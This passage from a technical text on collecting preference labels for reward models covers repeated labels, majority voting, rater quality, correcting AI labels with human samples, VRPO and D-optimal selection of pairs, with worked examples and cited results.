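The answer changes if pairs are expensive to prepare, for example because a doctor has to write the prompt. If preparing a pair costs $c_0$ and each label costs $c_1$, the best number of labels per pair is $\sqrt{\nu c_0/(\tau^2 c_1)}$. When preparing a pair costs eight times as much as a label, this gives four labels per pair, and the variance is a third lower than with one label per pair on the same budget.

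Repeated labels are also worth buying for test sets, to separate noise from bias. A few labels per pair are enough to estimate an average over many pairs, but estimating the probability for each pair takes many more. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, calculate that estimating a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 to within 10 percentage points takes 28 to 97 labels, depending on the probability and whether the confidence level is 75 or 95 percent.

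In *Clean or Annotate*, Chen, Yu and Bowman (2021) tested the choice on four older language tasks with a budget of 12,000 labels. They averaged the scores over two or three models.

| Use of the budget | Offensive language | Inference | Sentiment | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12,000 examples, one label each | 81.5 | 58.7 | 61.3 | 28.6 |
| 4,000 examples, majority of three | 80.4 | 56.9 | 59.8 | 26.9 |
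| 10,000 examples, two more labels on 1,000 suspected errors | 81.6 | 59.1 | 62.0 | 29.2 |

Majority labels did worse than single labels for every model on every task. To find suspected errors, the researchers trained a model and picked the examples with the highest loss. On the sentiment task, 57 percent of these labels were wrong. The gains from relabelling these examples are no larger than typical differences between seeds, so the case for relabelling them depends on the gains being consistent across tasks. Relabelling 1,000 randomly chosen examples did worse than using the whole labelling budget for single labels, at least for the one model they tried.

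### What a majority vote does to the target

Majority voting also changes what the reward model learns. If 70 percent of raters prefer A, the majority of three independent raters prefers A with probability

$$0.7^3+3\times0.7^2\times0.3=0.784.$$

A model trained on majority labels learns this number, however many pairs the developer buys.

| True $p$ | Majority of three | True reward difference | Learned reward difference |
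|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.648 | 0.41 | 0.61 |
| 0.70 | 0.784 | 0.85 | 1.29 |
| 0.90 | 0.972 | 2.20 | 3.55 |

Training on the majority vote of three labels inflates reward differences by half or more. In reinforcement learning, multiplying every reward by 1.5 has the same effect as cutting the drift penalty by a third, so the policy moves further than the raters' preferences justify. Even if the developer corrects for this distortion, the vote discards information. At $p=0.70$, a majority of three is about as informative as two separate labels. Training on the three labels separately avoids both problems.

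Whether the distortion is harmful depends on the target. If the 30 percent who chose B did so by mistake, and the developer wants the answer they would have given with more care, moving from 0.70 to 0.784 removes some of the error. Keeping only pairs on which all three raters agree raises the figure to 0.93 but discards 63 percent of the pairs. If the 30 percent are the low-income students in the admissions example, both procedures add bias against them.

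Targeted relabelling distorts preferences even more than a majority vote on every pair. Suppose 70% of raters prefer A, the model predicts this preference, and a developer collects two extra labels only when the existing label is B. The majority vote changes the label to A if both new raters pick A, so the share of final labels for A rises to 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.847. Adding every new label as a separate training example keeps the share at 0.7, because the average pair then contributes 1.6 labels, of which 1.12 favour A.

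### Cheap labels or careful ones

Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, study how much to pay for each reward judgement in reinforcement learning. The policy attempts a task several times, and each attempt, called a rollout, gets a noisy score. The REINFORCE algorithm then makes the actions in high-scoring rollouts more likely. If the noise averages zero and doesn't depend on what the policy did, it leaves the expected update unchanged and only adds variance, which shrinks as the number of rollouts grows.

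Let $c$ be the price of scoring one rollout and $\sigma^2(c)$ the noise variance at that price. A budget $B$ pays for $B/c$ rollouts, so the bound on the added variance is proportional to

$$\Phi(c)=c\,\sigma^2(c),$$

and the best price is the one that makes $\Phi$ smallest. Suppose the noise variance is $1+1/c$, so that no amount of money brings it below 1. At a price of 1, $\Phi$ is 2. At a price of 4, the noise falls from 2 to 1.25 but $\Phi$ rises to 5, because the budget pays for only a quarter as many rollouts. With a noise floor like this, the bound always favours the cheapest judgements.

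The best price to pay per judgement depends on the price curve. If the noise variance falls as $1/c^2$, the developer should buy the most careful judgements available. If it falls as $1/c$, as happens when the developer averages more independent raters, the price makes no difference. If a finite price removes the noise completely, paying that price makes $\Phi$ zero. Very cheap judgements also bring $\Phi$ close to zero, while prices in between make it larger.

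The rule leaves out the cost of producing each rollout. If each rollout in the noise-floor example costs 4 to produce, the best price for a judgement is 2 rather than the lowest available. The calculation is the same as for costly prompts.

Part of the result also applies to training a reward model, because label errors that average zero cancel out as the number of pairs grows. Random flips don't average zero, so they require a loss correction. The benefit of extra rollouts doesn't apply, because a trained reward model makes the same error each time it scores a given response.

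For label flips, the choice between cheap and careful raters depends on the price ratio of their labels. Suppose cheap labels have a flip rate of 30 percent, careful ones have a flip rate of 10 percent, and the loss corrects for both. On close pairs, a label's information is proportional to $(1-2\varepsilon)^2$, which is 0.16 for cheap labels and 0.64 for careful ones, so a careful label is worth four cheap ones. If a cheap label costs one dollar and a careful one costs five, $10,000 buys the equivalent of 1,600 clean labels from cheap raters and 1,280 from careful raters. If a careful label costs three dollars, the same budget buys the equivalent of about 2,130 from careful raters.

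The share of correct labels can understate the value of careful labeling. Sun and colleagues model a rater's ability as a factor $\beta$ that multiplies the reward difference before the rater chooses. In their example with normally distributed rewards, doubling $\beta$ raises the share of correct labels from 67 to 78 percent. On close pairs, the same doubling makes each label four times as informative about the reward.

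These comparisons all concern variance. Timor and colleagues also prove that a biased reward shifts the expected update by an amount that no number of rollouts removes. The bias is harmful only when it differs between actions, rather than adding the same amount to every reward. Collecting more labels does not remove bias in the labels either. In the example of the fluent wrong answer, if careful raters miss the mistake 10 percent of the time instead of 60, the correct answer's share of the labels rises from 32 to 72 percent. Even with unlimited cheap labels, the reward model would prefer the wrong answer, while a majority of a few dozen careful labels would usually favor the correct one.

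### Human labels or AI labels

AI labels are so cheap that a developer can collect enough of them to make the variance negligible, so the remaining error is bias. Suppose a developer wants to estimate how often people prefer a new policy's responses to an old one's, and the true rate is 0.70. An AI judge with a bias of 0.05 gives 0.75, for a squared error of 0.0025. With $n$ unbiased human labels on separate prompts, the expected squared error is 0.21/$n$. The two errors are equal at $n=84$, so human labels give a more accurate estimate, on average, only when the developer has more than 84 of them.

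A reward model has far more to learn than a single rate, so it takes more human labels to outperform biased AI labels. If people prefer A with probability 0.70 and a model predicts 0.75, its expected log loss is 0.0064 above the minimum. A linear head with 2,000 weights trained on $n$ human labels has an expected loss of about 1,000/$n$ above the minimum, by the $k/(2n)$ rule. If the AI labels have a bias of this size on every pair, human labels give a lower expected loss only when there are more than about 156,000 of them. With one weight, the same calculation gives 78 labels, close to the 84 for a single rate.

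This probably makes AI labels look better than they are, because it averages the error over ordinary pairs, while training pushes a policy toward the responses where the bias is largest. With only about 10,000 instructions, AlpacaFarm's human labels produced a better policy than its GPT-4 labels, even though the human labels were noisier. The developer also can't detect the bias without human labels for comparison.

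### Correcting many AI labels with a small human sample

Once a developer has some human labels, choosing between the two sources wastes information. Prediction-powered inference uses both. An AI system labels every item, people label a random sample, and the average gap between them in the sample corrects the AI average:

$$\hat p=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N g_i+\frac1n\sum_{i\in\text{sample}}(y_i-g_i).$$

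Here $g_i$ is the AI label and $y_i$ is the human label. The AI system's bias cancels on average. If $N$ is large, the remaining variance is the variance of $y_i-g_i$ divided by $n$.

Suppose the AI judge picks the new policy 75 percent of the time, people pick it 70 percent of the time, and an AI verdict differs from a single human verdict on 15 percent of prompts. The difference between the two verdicts on a prompt then has a variance of 0.15 − 0.05² = 0.1475. The table shows the typical error of each estimate in percentage points.

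| Human labels | Human labels alone | AI labels alone | AI labels with correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6.5 | 5.0 | 5.4 |
| 84 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 4.2 |
| 200 | 3.2 | 5.0 | 2.7 |
| 1,000 | 1.4 | 5.0 | 1.2 |

The correction helps only if the AI verdicts usually match human verdicts on the same prompts. If they differ on 25 percent of prompts, the variance of the gap between them is 0.2475, which is higher than the 0.21 from using human verdicts alone. Many preference tasks are near this limit, since InstructGPT's labellers disagreed with each other on 27 percent of comparisons. Multiplying each AI verdict by 0.4 before using it in the formula would reduce the variance to 0.18. A developer can estimate such a factor from the human sample.

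*Beyond Hard Labels* (Wang and Li, 2026) compared these options on three social-science datasets. The aim was to estimate regression coefficients, such as how the amount of hate speech differs between platforms. The table gives the error in percentage points for Qwen3-32B, one of the paper's three AI systems, which supplied a probability for each category. The learned correction first fits a small model that predicts the human label from the AI output.

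| Dataset and human labels | AI alone | Direct correction | Learned correction | Human alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion in news, 100 sentences with 5 judgements each | 16.80 | 9.82 | 11.30 | 12.35 |
| Hate speech, 300 comments | 3.84 | 5.62 | 4.78 | 5.23 |
| Protest events, 450 events | 4.06 | 4.53 | 4.30 | 5.19 |

Uncorrected AI labels had the lowest error on two datasets and by far the highest on the third, so it is risky to rely on them without evidence that their bias is small. Direct correction did worse than human labels alone on hate speech. The learned correction was never the best option in this table, but with AI probabilities as input it beat human labels alone for all three AI systems on all three datasets.

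Probabilities also worked better than hard verdicts from the same AI output, reducing the error of direct correction by 3 to 21 percent and of the learned correction by 0.6 to 4 percent. Wang and Li estimate that at small budgets, keeping the probabilities saved up to about 12 percent of the human labels, though for one AI system it saved almost none on hate speech. A developer who already pays for AI labels can store the probabilities at no extra labelling cost.

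Training a reward model this way means correcting the loss instead of an average. In terms of the reward difference $\hat d$, the corrected log loss is

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\big[\ln(1+e^{\hat d_i})-g_i\hat d_i\big]-\frac1n\sum_{i\in\text{sample}}(y_i-g_i)\,\hat d_i.$$

The first part trains on AI labels for all pairs, and the second pulls the reward differences towards the human labels. This works well if many pairs share the same weights, as in a linear head, but is riskier for a network that can memorise single pairs. If people label one pair in a hundred, and on one of these the AI label is 0.75 and the human label is 1, the pair has an effective target of 0.75 + 100 × 0.25 = 25.75. A probability cannot exceed 1, so the network would push the reward difference up without limit unless the developer stops training early or penalises large rewards. The method also doesn't correct mistakes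 that the human raters share.

### Using a better model to reduce variance

Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning*, use a similar correction without any outside labels. Their method, variance-reduced preference optimization (VRPO), first trains an auxiliary model on the human labels. This model can take both responses at once, so it can represent cycles. VRPO then trains the main model with a loss that has three parts:

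1. the usual loss on the human labels;
2. minus the loss the auxiliary model would expect on those same pairs;
3. plus the loss the auxiliary model expects on pairs freshly sampled from the policy that wrote the original responses.

If that policy is known, the second and third parts cancel on average.

This removes the variance that comes from the mix of pairs in the sample. In the earlier joke example, with equal numbers of comparisons for the three pairs, Bradley–Terry scores B, the answer without the joke, 0.22 above A. If half of the comparisons happened to be between A and B, it would instead score A 0.04 above B. An auxiliary model that has learned the raters' preferences for each pair can correct for an unusual mix, because it can predict what an average mix would have produced.

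VRPO doesn't remove the variance from label noise. Ye and colleagues prove that its gain vanishes for large samples if Bradley–Terry is correct and the main model can represent the true reward. The average error on every pair is then zero at the true weights, so the mix of pairs doesn't matter. VRPO also doesn't remove the bias of a wrong model. In the joke example, it would score B above A more reliably.

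The main experiments apply VRPO to direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, GPT-4o-mini preferred VRPO's responses to DPO's 77 to 81 percent of the time. The gain on summaries of Reddit posts was modest, which Ye and colleagues attribute to a poor match for the policy that wrote the original summaries. A third test used simulated labels on film reviews, with a best possible reward of 1. VRPO reached about 0.95 when both the auxiliary model and the original policy were right, 0.80 to 0.95 when one was right, and less than 0.80 when neither was.

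Lower variance may not account for all of VRPO's gain on Anthropic's data. VRPO also trains on fresh responses labeled by a more flexible model, which are in effect extra training data. Training DPO on the auxiliary model's labels would show how much that contributes, but the main comparisons don't include it. The researchers also switched VRPO from log loss to a hinge loss, which is zero once the preferred response leads by a set margin, because log loss made the gradients explode on this dataset, possibly for the same reason as the target of 25.75 above. In those comparisons, DPO with a hinge loss did worse than ordinary DPO, so the change of loss doesn't account for the improvement.

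### Choosing which pairs to label

A developer can also get more from the same number of labels by choosing pairs on which training runs disagree, because more labels reduce that disagreement but not disagreement between raters. Suppose the average prediction across training runs is 0.50 for each of two pairs. On the first pair, raters are evenly split and every run predicts 0.50. Another label there teaches the developer nothing, because 0.50 is already right. On the second pair, half of the runs predict 0.10 and half predict 0.90. If one of those predictions is right, a single label raises the developer's chance of picking it from 50 to 90 percent.

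Entropy sampling, a common selection rule, picks the pairs with predictions closest to 0.50 and therefore can't tell these two apart. D-optimal design can. It chooses the pairs that make the determinant of $S$ as large as possible, which makes the joint uncertainty about the weights as small as possible. Adding one pair with feature difference $x$ multiplies the determinant by

$$1+\hat p(1-\hat p)\;x^\top S^{-1}x.$$

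The last factor is the variance of the predicted reward difference, so a pair adds almost nothing if all training runs would predict nearly the same difference. The factor $\hat p(1-\hat p)$ is largest for close pairs, where a label gives the most information about the size of the difference.

In the earlier example with two features, nearly every training pair compared a response that had both a source and a worked example with one that had neither. Labeling another 100 pairs of that type would raise the determinant by 1 percent. Labeling 100 pairs in which one response has only the source and the other has only the example would instead multiply the determinant by 5. For pairs of this second type, the standard deviation of the predicted difference would fall from 0.41 to 0.18, and the share of training runs that rank the worse response higher would fall from one in five to about 3 percent.

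Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, tested D-optimal design on reward models. They trained small networks on embeddings from three language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, and applied the rule to the features just before the final linear layer. In each round, they used it to choose 125 to 1,000 pairs from about 20,000 candidates, then retrained the reward model. On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, D-optimal design and a version that also takes earlier labels into account did best among eight methods at ranking responses and at picking the best of 500. Their results also varied less between runs. Small batches with frequent retraining worked better than large ones.

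Shen and colleagues report the results as learning curves and don't give a single overall figure for the labels saved. They used existing reward models to supply the labels, so the test had no raters with opposed tastes. This matters because using the factor $\hat p(1-\hat p)$ assumes that a prediction near 0.50 means the two rewards are close. If the prediction is near 0.50 because two groups have strong and opposite preferences, the rule overestimates how much another label would reveal about a shared reward. Shen and colleagues also acknowledge that the method depends on good embeddings, since it can't detect a gap in features that the embeddings don't contain.

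They found further gains from comparing responses to different prompts. Sun and colleagues had argued for this, reasoning that such responses differ more in reward, so raters mislabel fewer pairs. A reward model can easily score answers to unrelated questions, but people may find them odd to compare, and these experiments can't show how reliable human labels would be.

Simpler rules can work too. *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (Yang, Cui and colleagues, 2024) compares ways of choosing one pair per instruction to label for continued DPO training. A policy based on Llama 3 8B wrote eight responses to each instruction, which gives 28 possible pairs. Choosing the pair with the smallest predicted reward difference worked better than choosing at random, and choosing the largest difference worked worst. The model correctly ranked only about 55 percent of the smallest-difference pairs,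 against about 63 percent of the largest-difference pairs, so it had more to learn from the close ones. Over several rounds, labelling more pairs early worked better than labelling more later.

Lin and colleagues recommend the opposite for data that already have labels. They train an initial reward model, drop the pairs with small predicted differences and train again on the rest. They report that this improves both reward models and policies. One of their measures, calibrated accuracy, is weak evidence because it averages the model's predicted probabilities. A model that ranks 70 percent of pairs correctly scores 0.54 if it always gives its choice a probability of 0.6, and 0.66 if it always gives 0.9. The improvement in the policies, which GPT-4 judged, is stronger evidence.

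The two findings can both be right, because the labels differ. Yang and colleagues used a reward model as the rater, which makes no random errors on close pairs. Lin and colleagues used human labels from Anthropic's dataset, and when they had GPT-4 judge a sample of pairs 12 times each, it agreed with the human labels less often on pairs with small differences. If raters followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly, close pairs would still be the most informative despite their noise. If dropping them helps, raters probably make errors that Bradley–Terry doesn't allow for, or the network memorises the noisy labels. A developer can check by having the same raters label a few hundred close pairs twice. If the raters mostly repeat their choices, close pairs are worth paying for.

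Any selection rule also changes the mix of pairs, which affects the rewards learned by a model that can't represent the raters' preferences. In the joke example, a rule that favoured comparisons between A and B would reverse their order. Choosing part of every batch at random therefore helps, because the developer can use the random pairs to check whether selection has shifted the rewards. If kept out of training, these pairs can also serve as test pairs for estimating noise, bias and variance.
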